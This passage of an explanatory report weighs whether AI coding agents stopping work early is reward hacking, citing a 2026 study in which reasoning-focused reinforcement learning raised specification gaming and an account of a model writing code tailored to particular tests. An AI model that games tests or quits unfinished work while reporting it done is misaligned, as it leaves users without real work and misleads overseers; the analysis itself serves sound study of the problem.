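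### Reinforcement learning and specification gaming

The best general reason to suspect reward hacking is the 2026 finding by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised rates of specification gaming in all four pairs of models they compared. The smallest rise, 32%, was in OLMo, whose earlier version had already learned from other models' reasoning traces. Rates rose by an average of 301% in coding tests and 43% in the others. Since most complaints about early stopping concern coding agents, this difference suggests that early stopping may be reward hacking too.

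But it doesn't settle the case. None of the tests involves a token budget, and gaming raised the model's score in them, which an early handover usually wouldn't. The researchers also had no access to the frontier models' training, so they can't say how much of the gaming comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that training produces. Part of the increase may come from greater competence, since some of the earlier versions struggled to get far enough in the harder tests to cheat.

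The one direct comparison gives no support to the idea that early stopping and specification gaming come from the same general tendency. If they did, the same models should be prone to both. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was one of the two models that gamed least in this study, yet it had the highest share of Tower of Hanoi failures that the judges attributed to giving up. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one model on two very different sets of tasks.

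Stronger evidence would have to come from a developer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic, which attributed some of Sonnet 3.7's special-casing (writing code to suit particular tests instead of solving the general problem) to training that had rewarded it. Similar evidence for early stopping would be training runs in which an agent scored higher when it quit with work unfinished and tokens left than when it continued, but no developer has published any.
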